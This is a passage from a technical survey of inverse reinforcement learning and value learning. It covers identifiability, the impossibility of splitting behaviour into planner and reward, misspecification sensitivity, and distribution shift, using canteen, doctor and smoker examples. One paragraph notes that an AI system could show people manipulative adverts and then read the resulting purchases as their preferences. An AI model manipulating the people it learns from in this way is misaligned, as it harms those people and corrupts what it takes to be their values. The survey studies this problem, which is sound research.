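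Amin and Singh let the experimenter design the environments. If any transitions are allowed, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically, even though their optimal demonstrator reveals less than a noisy one would. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed list, picking the environment expected to give the most information at each step works nearly as well as the best possible plan. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh point out that the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself, because the human and the robot share a single environment.

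These results are encouraging because we learn rewards to predict what people will do when their circumstances change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that patterns in people's behaviour can break down when a government changes its policy, because people adapt to the new rules. To predict how they will adapt, we need to know what they want. But the proofs require the demonstrator to want the same things in both environments. This is easy to arrange for a program, but Ana might come to want different things after moving to a new city. The two environments must also differ enough that small errors in measuring her policy don't become large errors in the inferred reward.

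### Hard choices reveal more than easy ones

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, proved that uncertainty can make people's preferences easier to infer. They studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor's values are represented by one number, c, the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack. The loss from failing to treat someone who is having one is 1 − c. A doctor who minimises the expected loss treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

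If every diagnosis is obvious, doctors with c = 0.1 and c = 0.9 make exactly the same decisions, and no method can tell them apart. Doubtful cases show where a doctor's decisions switch from no to yes. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula in the paper implies that 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The method also works for some kinds of bad judgement. For example, a busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, finding c is about as easy as before. If the observer has to work that out too, the method needs more decisions and some extra technical conditions.

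The proofs assume that the doctor minimises expected cost, but many people also care about risk itself. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Someone who already has €1,000 may well gamble, while someone with nothing takes the €50. The paper represents a person's attitude to risk as a separate function of the total reward. Even when the observer knows the reward, behaviour in one environment fits many such functions, some of which give wrong predictions in other environments. Watching the person in several environments helps here too.

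### When nobody knows how rational the demonstrator is

All of these results assume the observer knows a good deal about the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case without that knowledge. The observer knows the person's whole policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function. A planner-reward pair is *compatible* if running the planner on the reward produces the policy.

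Suppose the canteen always has both dishes, and Ana takes salad on Mondays and cake on Fridays. This is a complete policy for a world with two states, Monday and Friday, and two actions, taking salad and taking cake. A friend might explain that she prefers salad but gives in to temptation on Fridays. The table compares the friend's explanation with the three that Mindermann and Armstrong use in their proof and call degenerate.

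| Planner | Salad on Monday | Cake on Monday | Salad on Friday | Cake on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted: takes the better dish on Monday and cake on Friday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes salad on Monday and cake on Friday, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the dish with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the dish with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

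In every row, Ana picks salad on Monday and cake on Friday. The greedy planner picks the food with reward 1 each day, and the anti-greedy planner picks the food with reward −1. But what a helper should do differs greatly between rows. With the tempted planner, the helper should bring Ana salad on Friday, and with the greedy planner, cake. With the indifferent planner, it doesn't matter what the helper brings. With the anti-greedy planner, Ana hates everything she picks, so the helper should bring her cake on Monday and salad on Friday.

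The indifferent planner also proves the general theorem. It ignores its input, so we can replace its four zeros with any numbers and it will still produce Ana's policy. We can build such a planner for any policy in any environment, so if the observer will accept any planner, every reward function is compatible with everything Ana does. Mindermann and Armstrong rightly call the proof trivial, but the result is worse than the ambiguities of the rational case because more environments don't necessarily help. If we watch Ana in a hundred canteens, an indifferent planner with a longer list of actions can still reproduce her behaviour.

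A helper who knows this little can't guarantee a good result. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy π the helper follows from a state s, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s)

Suppose the helper must choose one of two dishes for Ana, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the helper brings a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A helper who always brings salad risks the full 2. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, half the maximum. No other policy has a better worst case, even one based on a lifetime of watching Ana.

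Looking inside the demonstrator doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Armstrong's earlier post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017) describes a simple agent that presses one button until somebody outside presses a switch, and then presses a different button. We know its entire program, but the same program fits three accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may always have wanted to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

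This matters for any AI that can influence the people it learns from. A system might show people a manipulative advert, watch them buy the product and conclude that they like it. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes such cases with planner-reward pairs. In one pair, people's reward stays the same and the advert makes them act against it. In another, the advert changes their reward and they act rationally throughout. Both pairs fit the behaviour, so the system can't tell from behaviour alone whether it has manipulated them.

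### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, even though they look contrived. In science, the same preference usually eliminates the countless odd theories that fit any set of measurements.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given any compatible pair, including the simplest, a short program can run the planner on the reward to get Ana's policy. A few more lines turn the policy into an indifferent planner and add a reward of zero. A few different lines turn it into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever Ana does, and add a greedy planner, which only picks the largest number from a list. Flipping the signs of both gives the anti-greedy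 pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

Flipping signs also works on the friend's explanation. The reversed reward makes salad worth −1 and cake 0, and the reversed planner takes the worse dish on Mondays. In this version, Ana prefers cake, denies herself on Mondays and eats what she likes on Fridays, which is not an absurd story. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the friend's, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

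The length of a program depends on the language. We could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the friend's explanation and every other pair takes millions of characters. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore prove their result only for "reasonable" languages, in which wrapping up a policy, running a planner or flipping a sign adds at most a small constant c to the length. They admit that computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This is a real gap in the proof, but it does little to justify the friend's explanation, because choosing a language to make that explanation short assumes that the friend is right.

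The constant c also matters because a simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. A ten-bit difference would therefore favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. The proof allows differences this large when c is ten bits or more, but it doesn't show that the friend's explanation would be the shorter one.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include all such details. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and even one person's answers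 can change with the order of the questions. Finally, thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

A planner that captured all of this would be complicated, but so is Ana's behaviour, and the shortest program that generates it could still include such a planner. So the conjecture may be false. Even if it is, the degenerate pairs and the pair with every sign flipped would be at most c bits longer.

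Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* also considers penalising programs that take a long time to run. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, so this penalty doesn't rule it out. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent on Mondays and greedy on Fridays.

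### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation, in any form, to what that person wants, and Christiano thought it was wide open.

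Like Shah, Christiano had in mind machines that do better than the people they learn from, which more accurate imitation can't produce. A perfect model of Ana would take cake on Fridays, as she does. A helper can work out whether to do the same only if it has a model of her mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". The usual machine learning method of improving predictions can't find such a model, because predictions don't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

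Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, they behave roughly rationally, and a simple model of errors is good enough. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science might never supply the missing model and might instead show that the question wasn't well defined. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem proves only that Ana's behaviour alone can't identify her true reward function, and leaves open whether she has one.

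### Assumptions that narrow the answer

The theorem still leaves Ana's behaviour predictable, since every compatible pair predicts it perfectly. The regret bound describes the worst case, so a helper who guesses might still do well. The theorem also applies only to an observer willing to consider every possible planner, and nobody does that in daily life. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake and can't be learned from behaviour alone.

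A few assumptions may be enough. Suppose Ana values each dish equally on Mondays and Fridays. This rules out the greedy and anti-greedy rows of the table, whose rewards depend on the day. Suppose also that when Ana says she regrets a choice, she chose the worse dish. If she regrets the cake on Fridays, she must then prefer salad. We can observe her regret, but we have to assume that it marks a mistake. Some people regret every pleasure, and for them this assumption would give the wrong answer.

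A more common assumption is that people are close to optimal. It rules out the anti-greedy planner, which does as badly as it can, but it doesn't settle what Ana wants on Fridays. Whether she prefers salad or cake, she gets it on one day out of two and loses half the available reward. An observer who assumes that she loses no more than a quarter has to reject both preferences and conclude that her tastes change with the day, while one who allows her to lose half can't rule out either. Laidlaw and Russell found the same problem with their doctors. Knowing only that a doctor's decisions are nearly optimal doesn't reveal c exactly, even with unlimited data.

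Observing several imperfect people can reveal more about what they value than observing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the demonstrators share a reward function and that the observer has an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best policy. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Suppose Ben and Cleo both want the same dish and nothing else, and each gets it at least half the time. Ben alternates between salad and soup, and Cleo alternates between salad and bread. The dish can't be soup, which Cleo never gets, or bread, which Ben never gets, so they must want salad, although neither is close to optimal.

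Kim and colleagues proved two versions of this result. In one, the error is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. In the other, nobody has to be close to optimal, but for every seriously wrong reward function there must be a demonstrator whose limit rules it out. They also constructed cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep making a sizeable error while theirs makes almost none. A constant reward still fits all the limits, so they need an extra rule to exclude it. For human values, setting the limits is the harder problem, because someone must already know something about Ana's values to say how far she falls short of them.

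### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. A film recommendation service has to infer this person's tastes while the person is still discovering them. In the paper's model, the learner repeatedly takes an action and sees the reward, while the observer sees only the actions.

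A learner is *no-regret* if the average reward it loses per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by recommending whatever it chose last time. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee to learn the full reward function. Suppose Ana tries salad, soup and cake once each and then eats only salad. Soup may have been almost as good as salad and cake awful, or the other way round. She behaves the same in both cases, so the observer won't know whether to bring her soup or cake when the salad runs out.

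A learner who settles into Boltzmann choices reveals more about her rewards, because she still sometimes chooses the dishes with lower rewards. Suppose the rewards are 1 for salad, 0.9 for soup and 0 for cake, and β = 1. Ana ends up choosing them about 44%, 40% and 16% of the time, and the observer can work out the gaps between the rewards from these frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the observer knows β and the rewards add up to a known total. Their bounds on how well the observer could match this learner's policy are still conjectures.

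So the Ana who chooses better reveals less about how much she wants each thing. Similarly, the doctors' easy decisions revealed nothing about c. An observer can learn something about how much a person wants each thing from their mistakes and close calls, but only if the observer knows how the mistakes arise.

### Acting on a set of possible rewards

A helper may not need to find the true reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the whole set.

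Suppose the observer has narrowed Ana's rewards down to two possibilities. Soup is worth 0.8 in both, but either salad is worth 1 and cake 0, or the reverse. A helper who brings salad or cake could lose the full 1, while one who brings soup loses 0.2 either way. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. A high value means that the helper needs more information before acting.

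Caution works well when the set of possible reward functions is already small. If any planner is possible, the set contains every reward function, and the cautious choice between two dishes is again a coin toss. Caution limits the damage from the ambiguity that remains after someone has made normative assumptions, but it can't replace those assumptions.

### What known-value agents add

Sampled agents can also supply the missing information, because their true rewards are known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried learning from these rewards in simulation, and also tried a version that assumes near-optimal behaviour instead.

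The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the labels contain information that behaviour lacks. That information is correct by construction for the sampled agents, but applying it to Ana assumes that her wants relate to her behaviour as theirs do. Suppose one group of agents prefers salad but gives in to temptation on Fridays, while another simply likes cake on Fridays. A network trained on the first group will infer that Ana wants salad on Fridays, and a network trained on the second will infer that she wants cake. Both groups behave exactly as she does, so no amount of watching her eat lunch will show which inference is right.

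## Proofs about wrong models of people and shifted populations

People who use inverse reinforcement learning assume one planner, usually a form of Boltzmann rationality, although they know that it doesn't describe people perfectly. A mismatch between the assumed planner and the real one is a *misspecification*. If slightly wrong planners always led to slightly wrong reward functions, psychologists could make the inference more reliable by gradually improving their models of people. Another option is to assume no planner and train a network on sampled agents to learn how behaviour relates to reward. Researchers have proved guarantees for both approaches, but only under conditions that are hard to check for people.

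### Wrong planners that do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about how a demonstrator plans the standard methods can withstand. They imagined an observer who knows the demonstrator's whole policy and chooses a reward function that would produce it if the demonstrator planned as assumed. They compared this reward with the true one by two standards. The looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies. The stricter one requires that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a helper can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

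An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality can still meet the looser standard. The observer gets the best policies right if and only if the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state is also the best one. The demonstrator must also take every action at least occasionally, although *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that many reasonable algorithms may not need this condition.

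Suppose the canteen always has three dishes, and Ana's true rewards are 1 for salad, 0.9 for soup and 0 for cake. She takes salad 60% of the time, cake 30% and soup 10%, because the cake tempts her and the soup is at the far end of the counter. No Boltzmann planner with her true rewards would produce these choices. An observer who assumes she is a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 sets cake's reward at 0 and infers ln(60/30) = 0.69 for salad and ln(10/30) = −1.10 for soup. A helper using these inferred rewards will correctly bring her salad, but if the salad runs out, it will bring cake because the observer has ranked cake above soup.

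If Ana gives in to temptation on most Fridays, the condition fails and the observer concludes that she wants cake on Fridays. Boltzmann-based inference therefore corrects for occasional slips but treats bad habits as evidence of what a person values. This is a serious weakness for learning human values, because habits such as smoking or putting off work are among the mistakes that people most want help with.

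By the stricter standard, the observer can be wrong only about β. A wrong β multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking. The error matters only when a helper has to compare these rewards with something measured separately, like the price of the salad.

The other standard planners tolerate less error. An observer who assumes that Ana is optimal can't tolerate any, because under that assumption everything she ever does counts as a best action. If she eats a single slice of cake, the observer has to rank cake equal to salad. By the stricter standard, the maximum causal entropy planner also tolerates only a wrong weight on its entropy bonus.

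The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy planners aren't safely interchangeable either. The traveller described earlier chooses between one complete route, worth 1.1, and a branch that later divides into two routes worth 1 each. With no discounting, a maximum causal entropy traveller takes the first route 36% of the time and the branch 64% of the time, because the branch leaves more choice. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 would infer that the branch is better by 0.59, when it is actually worse by 0.1.

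### Small errors with large effects

Observers also have to assume a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that if either is wrong, the standard methods aren't guaranteed to identify even the best policies correctly. They presumed that nearly correct assumptions would lead to nearly correct answers, but didn't prove it.

There is no such guarantee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can result in a distance of about 0.5 or more between the inferred and true rewards. The same holds for errors in the assumed transition probabilities.

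The cause is potential shaping. Suppose Ana's canteen serves lunch either on a plate or in a reusable box that she has to return one step later. She prefers the plate by 0.5, and her discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives 0.5 to the plate and 0 to everything else. Another keeps those rewards but adds 91 for taking a box and −100 for returning it. Under the observer's discount factor the additions cancel, since 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0, so the two reward functions fit equally well.

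If the observer happens to pick the second one, and a helper later plans with the correct discount factor, a box is worth 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1, so the helper brings Ana her lunch in a box, the opposite of what she wants. An error of 0.001 in the discount factor would have the same effect if the extra amounts were about ten times larger.

A helper who plans with the same wrong discount factor in the same canteen would still choose the plate, because the error in planning cancels the error in the inference. The problem appears when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the reward function in a setting where the extra amounts no longer cancel.

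Wrong transition probabilities cause similar trouble. Suppose a reward function gives Ana 10 for reaching the counter in time by the stairs and −40 for reaching it late. Her expected reward for taking the stairs is 0 if they get her there in time 80% of the time, and 1 if the figure is 82%.

Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. Someone who doesn't know that the salad has run out will take Ana's choice of cake as evidence that she prefers it to salad. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that such errors are catastrophic in some cases.

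The 2024 paper's most general result is that when a planner's policies change continuously with the reward, there is no guarantee that a small change in behaviour leads to only a small change in the inferred reward. This applies to the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy planners. For example, if Ana takes salad 51% of the time but appears to take it 49% of the time, the observer infers the opposite preference, and the distance between the two rewards is 1, the largest possible.

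This result is less serious than it sounds. With β = 1, if Ana chooses salad 51% of the time, salad is worth only 0.04 more to her than cake, so she loses almost nothing if the observer gets her preference backwards. STARC distances ignore scale, so they treat reversing a slight preference as being as bad as reversing a strong one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these distances are demanding and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

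The result about discount factors is more worrying, because the rewards and penalties involved can be large. An observer could avoid the problem by ruling out reward functions in which large rewards and penalties nearly cancel, but this only works if the true reward function isn't one of them. People do accept great hardship now for large benefits later, as when they study for years to enter a profession.

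### People who discount unevenly

A model of a person may have the wrong form of discounting as well as the wrong discount factor. With the usual *exponential* discounting, each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Many behavioural studies suggest that people are better described by *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full amount, where k measures impatience. The value falls steeply over the first steps of delay and more slowly after that, so people can change their minds as a reward gets closer.

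Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Each comes one step after the last, and k = 1. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

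What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict:

- A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change of mind, so they buy the membership and then go home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never buys the membership.

All three have the same reward function and discounting. An observer who assumed exponential discounting and saw the naive person's usual behaviour would have to conclude that the person enjoys buying gym memberships.

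A better model of discounting doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the observer knows exactly how a person discounts, and a helper wants to plan for that person more patiently, using exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate proved that the helper can't work out what to do from the person's behaviour alone. In nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, for each reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under the helper's discounting. The only exception is when the person and the helper give the same weight to a reward one step away, and even then the problem arises in some environments.

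The reusable box shows why. If k = 1, a reward of 50 for taking it and −100 for returning it cancel, because the person counts the later amount at half its value. A patient helper with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the box at 50 − 90 = −40 and avoid it. This is discouraging, because undoing someone's impatience is a natural example of how a machine could do better for people than they do for themselves.

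### When better models of people do help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) began *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a negative result about observers who describe the reward by a list of numbers (parameters) and choose the values that make the recorded behaviour most likely. They measured the error in the planner by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two planners give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities become more different.

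When actions can vary continuously, like the number of grams of salad Ana takes, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can make the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters more than half the largest possible. This holds for any recorded behaviour, even if it contains only the demonstrator's most likely actions.

The proof relies on a contrived demonstrator. Suppose the observer has recorded three servings of salad, weighing 212.4, 187.1 and 240.9 grams. The demonstrator chooses almost exactly as the assumed planner predicts, except for narrow spikes in probability at those three weights. The spikes barely affect the KL divergence, but they fall on the only weights in the record, so they can change the inferred reward completely. Hong and colleagues point out that a real person is unlikely to behave this way. Someone who often takes 212.4 grams of salad will probably take 212.5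 grams about as often.

They then proved a more hopeful result. It applies if both the true and the assumed planners are *strongly log-concave*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some fixed amount c. Roughly, once an increase in a parameter has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, and who won't switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes more rewarding. Under this condition:

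average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the planners

The average on the right covers the situations that the demonstrator actually encounters, and uses the demonstrator's true reward.

For example, suppose salad is worth 1 more than cake to Ana, and the observer knows that the gap is somewhere between −2 and 2. Ana's β is 1.1, but the observer assumes 1. After watching unlimited lunches, the observer will infer a gap of 1.1, which is off by 0.1. Here c is about 0.105 and the KL divergence is about 0.00095, so the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.13. A better estimate of β would lower both this bound and the actual error.

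Skalse and Abate criticise this result on three grounds. First, two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders, or have very different parameters but rank policies identically. Second, the proof assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Third, Hong and colleagues don't establish that log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues concede part of this. They describe a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity, and say they assume a single best reward to study misspecification separately from identifiability.

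The papers disagree partly because they measure distance differently. Hong and colleagues count the wrong β in the example as an error, while Skalse and Abate consider it harmless because it doesn't change which dish is better. Both papers show that tiny errors in the planner *can* be disastrous. Hong and colleagues also give a reason to expect that they often won't be, although nobody has proved that it applies to people.

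Even if it does, nobody can calculate the guarantee for a real person. The right side of the formula compares the assumed planner with Ana's real planner at her true reward, and an observer who already knew her planner and reward wouldn't need to infer anything. Checking how well the model fits her behaviour doesn't help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* explains that the maximum entropy model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some chance, whatever planner produced it. The fit can therefore be perfect even if the inferred reward isn't hers.

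### What a network learns from agents with known rewards

Supervised reward inference seems to avoid this problem, because it trains a network on sampled agents instead of assuming a planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved in *Supervised Reward Inference* that it works under certain conditions. Their network takes a state and several records of an agent's behaviour, and predicts the agent's reward in that state.

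As the number of training agents grows, the network's prediction approaches the average reward of all the agents that would have produced the same records. A helper who plans with this prediction then does as well, on average, as anyone could with the same information. The theorem has several conditions:

- The sets of states and actions are bounded in a suitable sense, as are the total rewards.
- The network is flexible enough to represent the correct answer, and its predictions change smoothly as its inputs change.
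- Training finds the lowest possible squared error.
- The labelled states cover every state that the helper could reach.
- The training agents and the new agent come from the same distribution of rewards and behaviour.

The proof first shows that the network's predictions approach the average reward. It then extends Ramachandran and Amir's result that the best policy for the average reward is also the best policy on average. Finally, it shows that if every prediction is within δ of the average reward, the helper loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

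Training may not find the lowest possible error in practice, but the last condition is the hardest to meet for human values. The theorem covers only behaviour within the *support* of the training distribution, which is roughly the range of behaviour that the sampled agents can produce. Suppose every sampled agent eats lunch, but Ana sometimes skips it. The network will still predict a reward for her, but the theorem doesn't limit how wrong that prediction can be.

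Behaviour inside the support can be misleading too, if people behave like the sampled agents but for different reasons. Training the network on more sampled agents then only brings it closer to an answer that is wrong for people.

### The smoker who complains

Statisticians have studied this problem in general terms. *Domain adaptation* is the use of a rule learned on one population to make predictions about another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go for yes-or-no questions. Applied to sampled agents and people, it is:

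error on people ≤ error on sampled agents + difference in behaviour + difference in what the behaviour means

The error is the average gap between the rule's answer and the correct probability. An experimenter can measure it on the sampled agents, whose rewards are known. The experimenter can measure the difference in behaviour by comparing how often each kind of behaviour occurs in the two populations and adding up the gaps, which only requires watching people. The last term is the average gap between the correct answers for sampled agents and for people who behave in the same way. Measuring it would require people whose rewards are known.

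Ben-David and colleagues also proved a version of the bound that ignores differences in behaviour too fine for the available rules to detect. Its last term is the lowest total error any single rule could achieve on the two populations. Measuring this term also requires people whose rewards are known.

Smokers who complain about smoking illustrate the terms. Some want to quit, while others are happy to smoke and merely grumble. The table shows two ways a sample of artificial smokers could differ from real ones.

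| | Want to quit | Complain, if they want to quit | Complain, if they don't | Complain overall | Complainers who want to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different wants: sampled agents | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| Different wants: people | 70% | 80% | 20% | 62% | 90% |
| Swapped complaints: sampled agents | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Swapped complaints: people | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

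In the top two rows, wanting to quit is rare among the sampled agents and common among people. Of every 100 sampled agents, 8 complain and want to quit, and 18 complain but don't want to quit. A network trained on them learns to give a complaining smoker an 8/26 = 31% chance of wanting to quit. Of every 100 real smokers, 56 complain and want to quit, and 6 complain but don't want to quit, so the correct probability is 56/62 = 90%. A helper who relied on the network would probably keep buying cigarettes for people who want to stop.

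The experimenter can at least see a warning sign, because 62% of people complain but only 26% of the sampled agents do. If 80% of people who want to quit complain and 20% of the others do, as in the sample, the experimenter can also correct the error. The share q of people who want to quit must then satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.62, so q is 70%, which gives the correct answer of 90%.

But the same warning could have another cause. Perhaps only 10% of people want to quit, as in the sample, but 60% of contented smokers complain because cigarettes have become expensive. Overall, 62% of people would still complain, but only 8/62 = 13% of the complainers would want to quit. The complaint rate is evidence that something has changed but doesn't identify what, so the correct answer could be far above the network's 31% or well below it.

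The formula from Ben-David and colleagues isn't much help with the top two rows, because its upper limit on the network's error is 1.13, and no error can be larger than 1. That limit is the sum of the network's error on the sampled agents (0), the difference in behaviour (0.72) and the difference in meaning (0.41). The network's actual error on people is 0.50.

In the bottom two rows, the two populations behave the same way, so watching them gives no warning of the network's error. Half of each population wants to quit, and half of each complains. Most of the sampled agents who complain want to quit, but most of the people who complain don't. Perhaps people who want to quit keep quiet out of embarrassment, while contented smokers complain about the price. The network gives a complaining smoker an 80% chance of wanting to quit, but the true figure among people is 20%. Its error is 0 on the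 sampled agents and 0.6 on people. Since the difference in behaviour is 0, all of the error on people comes from the term that nobody can measure by watching.

No test that uses only behavioural data can detect a change in what a complaint means, because the data are identical whether or not the meaning has changed. This includes detectors that compare people's behaviour with the training data.

Recording more kinds of behaviour might help in practice. For example, someone who buys nicotine patches probably wants to quit smoking. But that inference also assumes something about why people buy patches. However detailed the records are, we can imagine a population that produces the same records equally often but wants different things.

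Even a little information about people's rewards would help a lot, though. Suppose we knew what five complaining smokers wanted, and only one of them wanted to quit. This result would be 64 times more likely if 20% of complaining smokers wanted to quit than if 80% did. But it is hard to find five smokers whose wants we know, because asking them whether they want to quit only helps if their answers are correct.

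### Predicting an agent somewhere new

Changes in the environment can cause similar uncertainty, even when the observer knows exactly what an agent wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how well an observer can predict an AI system's decisions in a new environment. It makes three generous assumptions: the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, its expectations about its decisions are correct in the original environment, and the observer can see how well each decision turns out.

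One of their examples is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Two in five patients have a particular blood pressure level. The hospital then considers using the system for people who take a second drug, which gives all of them that level.

Bellot and colleagues describe two models of how the treatments work. Both match everything in the original data, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. But if everyone has the new level, B works for 80% of patients and A for 20% in the first model, while A works for 80% and B for 40% in the second. The observer doesn't know which model the system has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

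Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest version of this example, where the system sees nothing else about the patient, the observer can be sure that it won't choose A if:

P(B works, new level) + P(A fails, new level) > 1

Each term is the share of patients given that treatment in the original data who had both the new blood pressure level and that outcome. In the example the terms are 0.4 and 0.2, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90% of patients had already had the new level, the terms might have been 0.8 and 0.6, and the observer could have ruled out A.

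Neither term can be larger than the share of original patients who already had the level that the new environment imposes on everyone. The observer can therefore rule out a treatment only if that share is more than half. People should be even harder to predict, because they don't always choose what they expect to work best, and an observer trying to learn their values can't see how well each decision turned out for them.

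## Experiments on simulated agents with known rewards

The proofs show what can go wrong, and researchers can use simulated agents to measure how often and how badly it does in practice. Most of these experiments use the same kind of agent for training and testing, so a high score only shows that a method works when the kind of agent stays the same. A few experiments train on one kind of agent and test on another, which is closer to applying the method to people.

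### Learning how an agent plans

Shah and colleagues give an example of how an observer can misread a person's preferences by assuming the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses a lot of sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged the work. An observer who blames impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and a helper might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

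Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Their agents moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes failed and sent the agent sideways. There were six planners:

- The *optimal* agent planned perfectly.
- The *myopic* agent looked only a few steps ahead, so it could miss the largest reward altogether.
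- The *naive* agent discounted hyperbolically, like the naive gym-goer, and gave in to small rewards on the way.
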